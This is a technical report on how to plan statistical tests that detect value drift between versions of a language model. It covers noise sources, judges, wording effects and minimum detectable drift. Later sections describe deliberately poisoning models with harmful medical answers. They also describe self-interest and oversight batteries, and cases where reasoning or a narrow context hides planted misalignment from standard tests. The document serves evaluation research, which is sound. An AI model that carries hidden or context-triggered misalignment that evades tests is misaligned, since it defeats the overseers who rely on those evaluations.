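Generalizability theory helps evaluators plan studies with several sources of noise. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, where scores can depend on the questions, the raters and the day. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, classical test theory puts all measurement error into one term, whereas generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each source. A pilot, called a G-study, varies every source and estimates its variance. A D-study then uses those estimates to calculate how precise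 other designs would be.

Messing adapted this to language models. In his model, a score is the sum of an overall mean, effects of the item, the wording, the temperature and the judge, interactions between pairs of these, and two kinds of leftover noise. An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination, such as a judge who is unusually strict about one item. One kind of leftover noise belongs to a particular combination of item, wording, temperature and judge, and the other varies from repeat to repeat. With M judges, and leaving out the temperature terms, the projected variance of the mean score is:

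variance = item/n + wording/V + judge/M + (item × wording)/(nV) + (item × judge)/(nM) + (wording × judge)/(VM) + combination/(nVM) + repeat/(nVMK)

Each name stands for the variance from that source, and "×" within parentheses marks an interaction. An evaluator can see from the terms what adding items, wordings or judges would achieve. Adding items shrinks five of the eight terms but doesn't affect the wording, judge or wording-by-judge terms.

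Messing wrote the model for a single score. To plan a drift test, an evaluator can fit it to the score differences between two model versions that answered the same prompts and had the same judges. The item term then estimates ω², the item-by-wording term estimates γ², and the wording term estimates τ² if the wordings are shared templates. If each item has its own wordings, the wording term disappears.

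The projection's accuracy depends on the pilot. In Messing's simulations under his standard assumptions, the method always identified the most useful change to the design. But a pilot with few templates gives a very rough estimate of τ, which measures how much the shift varies between templates. With five templates and normally distributed shifts, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

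Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, ran into this difficulty in a study of brand recommendations. From 150 answers to five versions of one question, he estimated the reliability of five repeats at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. He concluded that he could not determine from these data how many repeats to use. An earlier edition recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but he withdrew them after finding that they were based on synthetic data. None of his data concern values. He is also affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.

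### What cancels in a comparison of two versions

Many of the effects in Messing's model matter for a single score but not for a drift test. Pairing removes a judge's constant bias just as it removes shared item difficulty. If a judge scores every answer five points too low in both March and June, the difference is still correct. What remains of each source is its interaction with the version:

| Source | Cancels | Remains |
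|---|---|---|
| Item | Both versions are cautious about retirement savings | The update changes advice on retirement more than advice on insurance |
| Wording | A request for brevity makes both versions equally bolder | A request for brevity makes only the June version bolder |
| Judge | The judge is equally harsh toward both versions | The judge prefers the June version's style |

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, builds this into the error formula for comparisons between AI systems. The formula includes only the variances of the system's interactions with items and judges, plus random noise. The system-by-judge variance is divided by the number of judges, not the number of items, so in a study with one judge, adding items can't reduce the error below a floor, as with a single template.

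Anand estimated that floor using nine judges and 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). With one judge and unlimited items, two systems would have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the item set, for the difference to be statistically significant. One of the nine judges was deliberately weak, and the floors were lower without the least suitable judges. Judges probably disagree less about how two versions of one model differ than about how 14 separate models differ, but Anand did not test this.

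Test conditions can also introduce errors that don't average out across items. Kaplan found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about three points between server instances. If an evaluator tests the March version on one server and the June version on another, the difference between servers affects every item. If both versions are still available, running them on the same server avoids this problem. Otherwise, null tests should compare answers from different sessions, because two samples from one session share the same conditions.

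### When a judge's bias does not cancel

Kaplan argues that drift detection doesn't require a judge more capable than the model it scores, because the judge's blind spots and biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after the change. He cites his null tests, which found no difference apart from noise. Those tests show that a constant bias cancels out, but they can't show that the bias stays constant when the model changes, because each test involves only one version of the model.

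An update could change a model's style as well as its values. If the June version writes longer answers and the judge scores longer answers as more cautious, the score rises even if the advice is the same. Kaplan's classifier had a related weakness, because it assigned a category even to replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. An update that made misunderstandings more common could therefore look like a change in values. A hosted judge can also change between March and June, so the evaluator should store the March answers and score both sets with the same judge at the same time.

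Even a judge with constant error rates can distort the size of a shift. For yes-or-no scores, the measured shift equals the true shift multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity is the share of true positives the judge recognizes and specificity is the share of true negatives it recognizes. When Kaplan checked his classifier on medical answers of known quality, it labeled 77% of the harmful answers harmful and all of the correct ones safe. At those rates, a true rise in harmful answers from 10% to 50% would be measured as a rise from 7.7% to 38.5%, or about 31 points instead of 40, although a null test would still give zero. If the noise stayed the same, detecting a given true shift would take about 70% more items than with a perfect judge.

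Adding judges reduces the version-by-judge noise only if their errors differ. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of math lessons, and the models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with human experts' ratings. A panel of such judges could share a preference for the later version's style, and averaging their scores would not remove it. To detect a shared bias, researchers need to compare the judges' scores with human scores for both versions.

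Another option is to show the judge one answer from each version and ask which is more cautious. In Anand's experiment, asking for a preference instead of a score nearly eliminated the system-by-judge noise, but it introduced a position bias, with systems winning 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so Anand warns that it is "not a constant that cancels". Showing the judge every pair in both orders balances the position bias.

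### Batteries with few items

The threshold of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the evaluator knows the standard error. In practice the evaluator estimates it from the same data, and with 20 or 30 items the estimate is itself noisy. The t-distribution allows for this by setting a higher threshold. The table assumes that the item averages follow a bell curve:

| Independent groups | Correct 5% threshold | False alarm rate with 1.96 | Minimum detectable effect, in standard errors |
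|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 12% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 6.5% | 2.95 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 6% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3% | 2.8 |

The threshold depends on the number of groups, not the number of answers in each, so an evaluation with eight questions belongs in the second row even if it has thousands of answers.

Miller's clustered formula adds a small error in the same direction. It divides by the number of groups instead of the usual number of groups minus one, so with 20 equal groups the standard error is 2.5% too small. The simplest bootstrap, which redraws items at random and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redrawn means as the interval, has both problems. With 30 items, its interval is about 6% too narrow.

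If every item has the same number of wordings and repeats, the evaluator can average the differences within each item and run an ordinary one-sample t-test on the n averages. Unequal groups need more care, because a few large ones can dominate the result. *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026), an econometrics paper, lists the usual options: standard errors adjusted for few groups (CR2 and CR3), a t-distribution with fewer degrees of freedom, and the wild cluster bootstrap. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb's *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) is a practical guide to these methods.

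A common form of the wild cluster bootstrap tests for drift by flipping signs. The evaluator multiplies all the differences in each group by the same random sign, +1 or −1, recalculates the t-statistic, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a value as large as the real one. Grouping by 20 items gives about a million sign patterns, but grouping by five templates gives only 32, and reversing every sign in a pattern leaves the absolute value of the t-statistic unchanged. The smallest possible p-value with five templates is therefore 2/32, or 6.25%, so the test can't reach the 5% level however large the shift is. A significant result at that level requires at least six templates.

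## Measurements of where the noise comes from

To use the sample-size formula, an evaluator needs estimates of the noise from answers, items and wordings. Researchers have measured these most thoroughly on capability and safety tests. Measurements on value questions are scarcer, and most describe one model's score at one time. They show how much rewording a question changes a model's score, but rarely how much it changes the difference between two versions of the model.

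### Noise in the difference between two models

Wang (December 2025, since revised) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many capability tests and measured how much of the variance in each pair's score difference came from the choice of questions and how much from randomness in the answers. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from questions was typically less than half that from answers. The same problems are hard for models of similar ability, so pairing removes most of the question noise but none of the answer noise.

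Wang also found that the total variance can be easily predicted from a model's mean score, p. When each model answers each question once, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is close to p(1 − p). An unpaired comparison would have twice that variance.

The rule follows from simple assumptions about a test. Suppose a model's chance of success varies across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so it gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Half of the total variance, p(1 − p), is then variation between questions, and the other half is answer noise. If a second model has the same chance of success on every question, the variation between questions cancels in the difference between the two models' scores, and their answer noise adds up to p(1 − p).

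Putting this total into the sample-size formula gives a quick count for a test with one repeat from each version:

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / δ²

| Mean score | Items for a 10-point shift | Items for a 4-point shift | Items for a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 196 | 1,230 | 4,910 |
| 30% or 70% | 165 | 1,030 | 4,120 |
| 17% or 83% | 111 | 692 | 2,770 |
| 10% or 90% | 71 | 442 | 1,770 |

The rule reproduces one of the HumanEval figures given earlier. With 164 problems and a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the smallest significant difference for a paired test with one answer per problem is about 8 points.

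All of these tests had correct answers, and value batteries may be noisier than the rule predicts. For the invented financial-caution battery, the table gives 692 items for a four-point shift, but the full formula gave 1,531. The model has the same 83% chance of a cautious answer on every item, so pairing has no variation between items to cancel, and each version contributes the full p(1 − p) in answer noise. Wang found noise near this higher level on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models scored close to chance. A model that is undecided on most of a battery's dilemmas would probably be similarly noisy, so an evaluator without pilot data should double the table's counts. The counts also apply only to independent items, because Wang did not correct for related questions.

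A pilot gives better noise estimates if the evaluator keeps the score of every answer. In Wang's example with 100 questions, an estimate based on how much the mean scores of five full runs varied had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on disagreements within each question. Wang also tested estimating item variance without subtracting the leftover answer noise. With five answers per question on MATH500, the typical error was 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

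### Noise in the score of a whole pipeline

Messing measured something different, namely how much an average score would change if someone repeated the evaluation with other items, wordings and judges. His safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded his salary. He collected responses from four models to 36 prompts and had three judges rate the 141 usable responses under five wordings of the rating instructions, eight times each. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judges, he gave three models 200 questions in four wordings. The main shares of the variance were:

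| Source | AILuminate (safety) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | no judge |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | no judge |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% | no judge |
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Categories of items | under 5% | 7.7% |
| Item × tested model | not separated | 10.5% |
| Tested model | not separated | 6.7% |
| Wording | under 0.5% | 2.7% for all wording terms |

These percentages describe the variance of the overall mean in the designs Messing ran. The AILuminate mean averages over 141 items but only three judges, which is one reason the judges' share is so large. Using ten times as many items would have removed only about a third of the variance. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only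 another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Judges account for so much of the variance on AILuminate partly because they rated 94% of the responses safe, which left little other variation. Most of the variance came from borderline cases, where judges differed over whether a refusal was adequate. The three terms that involve judges made up 73% of the variance, and their share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge, so the result did not depend on a single unusual judge.

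The same kind of noise explains why the coverage of his one-judge, one-prompt intervals on Chatbot Arena fell to 78%. Averaging over three automated judges and five prompts also raised agreement with human voters, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly. This suggests that direct comparison leaves less judge and prompt noise to average out.

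The largest share of the noise on AILuminate, 43.8%, comes from how strict each of the three judges is on average. This share is the least worrying for a drift test because it cancels if the same judges score both versions. A judge's preference for one version would not cancel, and Messing notes that his model does not capture such interactions between judges and tested systems.

### Why the two studies disagree about repeats

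Wang recommends averaging over repeats. Messing found that repeats help very little, with repeat noise contributing less than 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate. They differ mainly because Messing studied one mean score, while Wang studied the difference between two models on the same items. On MMLU, variation between questions made up about 80% of Messing's total variance, and comparing two models question by question would remove most of that.

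Anand makes a similar distinction in terms of generalizability theory, where the "object of measurement" is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. Messing treats the item as the object, which suits a study of how reliably judges label texts. Anand treats the system as the object because a benchmark is meant to distinguish systems.

The word "repeat" also means different things in the two studies. On AILuminate, Messing collected one response to each prompt from each model and had the judges rate it repeatedly. The figure of under 0.5% therefore measures how inconsistently a judge rates a fixed response, and randomness in the tested model's answers is counted as part of the item variance. On MMLU, he collected repeated answers from the tested models, so that experiment is the fairer comparison with Wang's.

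In a paired comparison, unlimited repeats would cut the total standard error by 55% if the standard error from items is half that from answers, which is a cautious reading of Wang's MATH500 result. In Wang's comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, the standard error from items was a sixth of that from answers, so unlimited repeats would cut the total by 84%.

Neither study shows that repeats are better than new items for the same number of model calls. Messing's least accurate plan repeated every MMLU question three times while unused questions were still available. Wang's gains apply when the set of questions is fixed.

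A drift test resembles Wang's case because both versions answer the same battery and the evaluator wants the difference between them. Value batteries are also often short and hard to extend, which makes repeats worthwhile. However, Wang's tests used no judge, so they do not show how much noise a judge would add. Messing's analysis applies in full if the evaluator also wants to publish the June version's caution score as a standalone result.

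### Moral dilemmas asked in many forms

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) has the most detailed measurements on value questions. Huang put 20 established moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. The topics include sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. The study used 1.35 million calls.

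Despite all those calls, no comparison uses more than 18 independent dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about veterinary care. Huang computed the intervals by resampling dilemmas, and notes that the calls make the cell estimates stable but don't add degrees of freedom. One of the main estimates, discussed below, is 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.58. Its standard error is about 0.08, so a study with the same noise would have 80% power to detect a true effect of about 0.23. Detecting an effect half that size with the same power would take about 72 dilemmas, and more calls on the existing 18 would barely help.

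Huang measured each model's stance by asking how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 equivalent forms of the question. The forms varied the numerical scale, its direction, the phrasing ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and which of the two courses the model rated. Stance runs from −1 (always follow the rule) to 1 (always serve the greater good). After removing repeat noise, Huang found that the standard deviation between forms of a model's stance on a dilemma ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across configurations, with a median of 0.14.

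Generalizability, here the share of variance that reflects real differences between dilemmas, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, so two forms chosen at random rank the dilemmas in nearly the same order. One form may still not be enough to detect drift. Generalizability is high partly because the dilemmas differ so much, with stances covering at least two thirds of the scale in every configuration, while a drift test has to detect a much smaller change in the average stance.

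Repeats accounted for only 9.8% of the variation between forms in the median configuration, and 27.9% at most. Real differences between the forms accounted for the rest. When Huang put the same form of the same dilemma to a model repeatedly, the answers were all identical in 40% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. The phrasing of the question mattered most, followed by the combination of phrasing and scale direction, then scale direction alone. Switching between a 0 to 10 scale and a 0 to 100 scale made almost no difference. An evaluator who uses ratings like these will learn more from adding a second form than from repeating the first.

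### Yes/no questions and false drift

Huang found much larger effects when asking for a yes or a no. A model that answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?", but many models gave the same answer to both. Huang measured this bias on a scale from −1 (always no) to 1 (always yes). With thinking switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. Huang flags this estimate because the model gave fewer usable answers than planned. Every configuration had at least one kind of response bias whose interval excluded zero.

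Such a bias cancels in a drift test only if both versions share it. Claude Sonnet 5, a later model in the same line, scored 0.07 with thinking off. If the two models had the same moral stance, an evaluator who asked only "Do you approve?" would still find that support for serving the greater good had risen by about 49 percentage points, half the change in the bias. An evaluator who asked only "Do you oppose?" would find that it had fallen by the same amount. Averaging the two estimates removes the false shift.

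Balancing the questions does not always remove every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning, had a yes/no bias close to zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and varied which label meant which, its answers favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42 (the estimate with the wide interval mentioned above). This bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb. It therefore depends on the question format as well as the model.

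Reasoning settings also changed the biases. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's yes/no bias toward zero by 0.70, so evaluators who gave one version more time to reason in a drift test could mistake this shift for a change in values. Requesting the same setting for both versions may not prevent this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls at the low-effort setting. Evaluators should record how much reasoning each version actually did.

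The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had little preference between the answers and nearly vanished where it had a strong one. A small change in values is most likely to change the answer on the low-preference items, so balancing their forms is better than dropping them, even though dropping them would make a battery look more stable.

Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had a separate judge record which course they chose. Judges from two model families found a clear choice in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. The two families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and never recorded opposite choices. The median correlation between the recorded choices and the graded stance was 0.87. Judges disagreed far more on AILuminate, where they had to decide whether a response was safe enough. If the battery allows it, an evaluator can therefore avoid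 much of the judge noise by asking the judge to report what the model decided.

### How far wording moves value scores

Other studies find that the response format can change value scores a great deal. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that reversing the numbers on a moral questionnaire's six-point scale can change the scores. The researchers could not tell which direction was closer to a model's real profile, so they averaged the two.

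Paraphrasing tends to have smaller effects. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models made decisions about clinical cases that pitted one value against another. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed those values, changing 20% to 100% of the words. At every level of rewording, the models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they saw the identical text again. This difference was not statistically significant, but that does not prove the paraphrases had no effect. Reversing the ethical content raised the rate sharply. The rate does not show whether the changed decisions went in the same direction, which would shift a mean score, or cancelled out.

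The type of battery also seems to affect how much scores vary with the wording of the instructions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which asks respondents to rate 40 short descriptions of people, and on 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on requests for advice on Reddit. They wrote the instructions for each task in five ways. The standard deviation across the five versions averaged 9.3% of the mean score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the advice questions. If a model chose the option representing security in 20% of the advice questions, a standard deviation of 2.5% of the mean would be half a percentage point.

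That comparison favors the advice questions because their average covers far more items, which gives wording effects that differ between items more chance to cancel. A battery of 40 advice questions might not be as stable. The two instruments also measured largely different things. Across models, the values in the questionnaire correlated with those in the advice at only 0.32, so an update could plausibly shift one without the other.

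The context in which a model answers can affect its answers more than the exact wording of the prompt. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B stated preferences between countries while writing in contexts such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Changing the context shifted these preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions, which was tested with 63,000 answers for each set of wordings. A battery set entirely in one context therefore has a weakness similar to that of a battery whose items all share one template.

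Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave twenty models scenarios about cultural values in which both options were legitimate. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers framed the questions differently, yet the models kept roughly the same rank order across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. The stable order suggests that models share much of the effect of framing, which is encouraging for paired comparisons. But a drift test measures the gap between two models, which can double or halve without changing their order.

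Didenko and colleagues also cite an experiment that used GPT-4 as a judge. Six repeats gave 60.9% agreement, while three repeats with balanced answer positions gave 62.5%, a small gain at the same cost.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how wording affects a measured difference. Researchers gave models the Political Compass questionnaire, which scores respondents on economic and social axes from −10 to 10, in more than one language. GPT-3.5's economic score shifted by 2.125 points between languages with the official wording, but by only −0.031 with a paraphrased questionnaire. Other differences between languages persisted, and pooled across models, agreement between responses to the two questionnaires was at least 0.92. A difference between two conditions can therefore disappear when the wording changes,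 even if agreement on individual answers is high. The study compared languages rather than versions of a model, but a drift test also subtracts one condition's score from another's, so an evaluator who finds a shift with one set of wordings should check it with another.

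## Experiments with drift planted on purpose

Noise estimates show how precisely a test can measure a shift, but not whether it would detect a real one. After an ordinary update, nobody knows how much the model truly changed, so when a test finds no shift, there may have been none or the test may have missed it. Researchers can get around this by planting drift, which means fine-tuning a model on data meant to change its behavior. They repeat this at several strengths and see which ones the test detects.

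### Harmful advice in measured doses

Kaplan planted drift in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only Qwen has a reasoning phase, which an evaluator can switch off. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. A chosen share of the answers, which he calls the dose, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. He trained Qwen at doses of 0%, 100% and nine values in between, and Llama at 0, 75, 90 and 100%.

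He gave the models three batteries:

- **Self-interest** (30 items in six wordings each) asks whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require.
- **Oversight** (30 items in six wordings each) asks whether the model would accept being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests** (35 items in one wording each) comes from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and checks whether the model refuses.

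Each version answered every wording twice, giving 360 answers per version on each of the first two batteries and 70 on the third. A separate model scored each answer as aligned or not, counting hedged answers as not aligned. The first two batteries resemble the value questions in this report, so their noise figures apply here more directly than those from math or coding tests.

Kaplan measured drift against the version trained only on correct answers, not against the original model, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Training on correct medical advice alone cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. A comparison with the original model would have included these drops in the measured effect of the harmful advice.

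### Null tests in practice

Each version answered everything twice, so Kaplan ran a null test comparing the first set of answers with the second for 40 combinations of model version and settings. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected at a 5% false alarm rate. The interval excluded zero in 1 of the 40 on oversight and in none on harmful requests.

Forty null tests are a fairly weak check on the false alarm rate. Two alarms in 40 are compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. Pooling the three batteries gives 3 alarms in 120, which narrows the range to between 0.5% and 7% and makes it unlikely that the error formula is badly wrong.

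In the null test, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. A drift comparison between versions averages two answers per wording on each side instead of one, which reduces answer noise by a factor of √2, so the equivalent gap is about 2 points.

A null test can also expose faults in the measurement setup. Kaplan developed his method in an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether techniques for running models more cheaply make their answers worse. In one of these techniques, speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and the full model checks it. Under the strict form of the checking rule, the output provably follows the same distribution as the full model's own, so any measured loss of quality points to chance or a software mistake. During development, this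 comparison exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like real effects. In the final run, it showed a small loss for Llama of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27, which Kaplan could not explain. An evaluator of drift can run a similar test by sending an unchanged model through every server, prompt template and scoring script that will be used for the updated version.

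The null test should also follow the same schedule as the real one. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines a common way of monitoring a judge, rerunning a test at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The 5% rate applies to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance, so an evaluator who looks repeatedly needs a sequential method that accounts for repeated testing.

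### The smallest drift the batteries could detect

Kaplan computed the minimum detectable drift for comparisons in which little or nothing had changed. The figures are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful or correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% dose and 0% dose | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
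| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% dose and original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% dose and 0% dose | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% dose and original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest figures differ mainly because the models start with different rates of aligned answers. Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on and about 85% with it off, while Llama gave it about 63% of the time. Yes-or-no answers vary most when the two outcomes are equally likely, so Llama's answers vary more than Qwen's.

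These results test the planning rules in the previous section. If all 360 answers were independent and each version contributed the full variance p(1 − p), the minimum detectable drift would be 7.5 points for Qwen with reasoning off and 10.1 for Llama. Both are close to what Kaplan found. Wang's rule for capability tests halves the variance and would give 5.3 and 7.1, which are too low here. The rule fits only Qwen with reasoning on, where it predicts 3.2. Doubling the capability-test counts therefore seems sensible for undecided models.

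The square-root rule gives the number of items needed for any other target. If 30 items are enough to detect a drift of 6.5 points, detecting 5 points takes 30 × (6.5/5)², or about 51. For Llama, it takes 30 × (10.8/5)², or 140. Kaplan's range of 50 to 140 items for a five-point drift comes from these two results. The same rule gives between 170 and 760 items for the harmful requests, which had only one wording per item.

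He also split the variance of a single pair of answers into three sources. The judge accounted for 2 to 16%, the tested models' own randomness for 73 to 96%, and true differences between items for the rest, at most 25%. He concludes that more questions would improve precision and a better judge would barely help. However, he estimated the judge's share by having the same judge rescore the same replies, so it covers only the judge's inconsistency with itself and not the differences between judges that dominated Messing's safety data.

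### Ceilings, and why one setting says nothing about another

At 3 points, the self-interest test looks most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on. The planted drift shows otherwise. This table gives the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in points, relative to the 0% dose:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
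| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the test detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same questions on the same models detected it at 50%, even though the answers were noisier. The minimum detectable drift in points is therefore a poor guide to which setting will reveal a change.

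Part of the explanation is a ceiling effect. A model near the top of the scale gives steadier answers, but it also has less room to show a shift. With reasoning off, the 75% dose cut the odds of an aligned answer to about a fifth, which lowered the aligned rate from 88% to 57%. With reasoning on, the same cut in odds from a starting rate of 97% would have lowered the aligned rate by about 12 points. The ceiling could therefore have shrunk the drift from about 30 points to 12, but the measured fall was 1.2 points, so something else accounts for the rest of the reduction.

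In a separate run at the 75% dose, Kaplan found that just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, reduced drift from 21 points to 5. He offers two explanations besides the ceiling. The training answers contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. His data do not distinguish between these explanations. The change that reasoning hid also appeared outside the battery. On medical questions held out from training, the 75% version gave harmful answers 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

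Context can hide drift in the same way. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on recipes, of which 10 to 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. At every percentage tested, the models gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. They did give misaligned answers to questions that involved fish or the sea, and gave more of them when more of the recipes were poisonous. Adding more standard questions would have made the estimate of zero more precise without revealing the drift.

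For an evaluator, this means covering the settings that users will meet before refining the estimate in any one of them. It also helps to write items on which the starting model scores well away from both ends of the scale. Using a finer scale doesn't remove the need for such items. When a second judge rated Qwen's replies from 1 to 7, 97% of those from the 0% dose received a 7, so the hidden drift didn't show in these ratings either.

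### The design effect grows with the drift

In Kaplan's comparisons, the design effect was larger where the drift was larger:

| Self-interest comparison with the 0% dose | Drift, in points | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% | −12.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama, 75% | −18.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% | −30.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama, 100% | −30.6 | 2.7 |
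| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% | −42.9 | 3.0 |

When a model drifts, some items shift a lot and others hardly at all, and different wordings of the same item tend to shift together. If the model hasn't changed, the wordings have no true shift in common.

Differences between items affect the average more than their share of the variance in single pairs suggests. At the 100% dose with reasoning off, they made up 25% of the variance of a single pair of answers. But each item had 12 such pairs, and averaging over them reduces the answer noise but not the item's own shift. With a design effect of 3.0, differences between items account for about three quarters of the variance of the mean. Unlimited further answers to the same 30 items would have narrowed the interval by only about 13%.

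A pilot on an unchanged or barely changed model therefore understates the variance. With reasoning off, Kaplan's comparison of the original Qwen with the 0% dose had an interval of about ±4.5 points. A planner relying on that interval would conclude that 25 items are enough to measure drift to within 5 points. At the 75% dose, the interval was about ±9 points, and reaching ±5 would take about 100 items.

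The error matters less for detecting a small drift if the drift is spread broadly across items. Kaplan's intervals and design effects imply that the true shift varied between items with a standard deviation of roughly 20 points at the 75% dose and 26 at the 100% dose, about two thirds of the average shift in each case. At the same ratio, a five-point drift would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, which would add very little noise. But if the five-point average came from a 50-point fall on one item in ten, the standard deviation would be 15 points, and detecting the drift would take about 120 items instead of 51. The planner can't learn from a pilot on an unchanged model how concentrated a future shift will be, and so has to assume a standard deviation or borrow one from an experiment with planted drift.

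### What a null result can rule out

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound to show how large a drift could exist despite a null result. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. He uses 90% because he runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to show that the drift is not below the bottom of the range and one to show that it is not above the top.

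| Self-interest comparison | Measured drift | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% dose and 0% dose | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | ±2.9 |
| The same, second training run | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | ±4.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful or correct examples in the prompt | 0.9 | −0.6 to 2.5 | ±2.5 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% dose and 0% dose | −4.7 | −9.2 to 0.3 | ±9.2 |
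| Llama: 0% dose and original | −2.2 | −8.6 to 4.2 | ±8.6 |

None of the five comparisons showed significant drift, but they support different conclusions. In the third, each question followed 100 medical exchanges in the same conversation, with no further training. The result rules out all but a small effect of harmful examples on this battery. The fourth result is compatible with a fall of 9 points. The 25% dose probably caused real drift that 30 items were too few to confirm, since higher doses produced large falls in the same setting.

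The first row is the comparison that gave a very different result with reasoning off. The bound of ±2.9 is correct for answers given after reasoning, but the same trained model fell by 30 points when it answered without reasoning. The bound also leaves out differences between servers, which affect the doses measured with reasoning on.

An evaluator who wants to show that a model has not drifted should plan for that from the start. If the true drift is zero, the 90% interval has an 80% chance of fitting inside a chosen range when that range extends 2.93 standard errors on each side of zero, slightly more than the 2.8 needed for detection. For Qwen with reasoning off, showing that drift is within ±5 points would take about 55 items if the true drift were zero and about 110 if it were 2 points.

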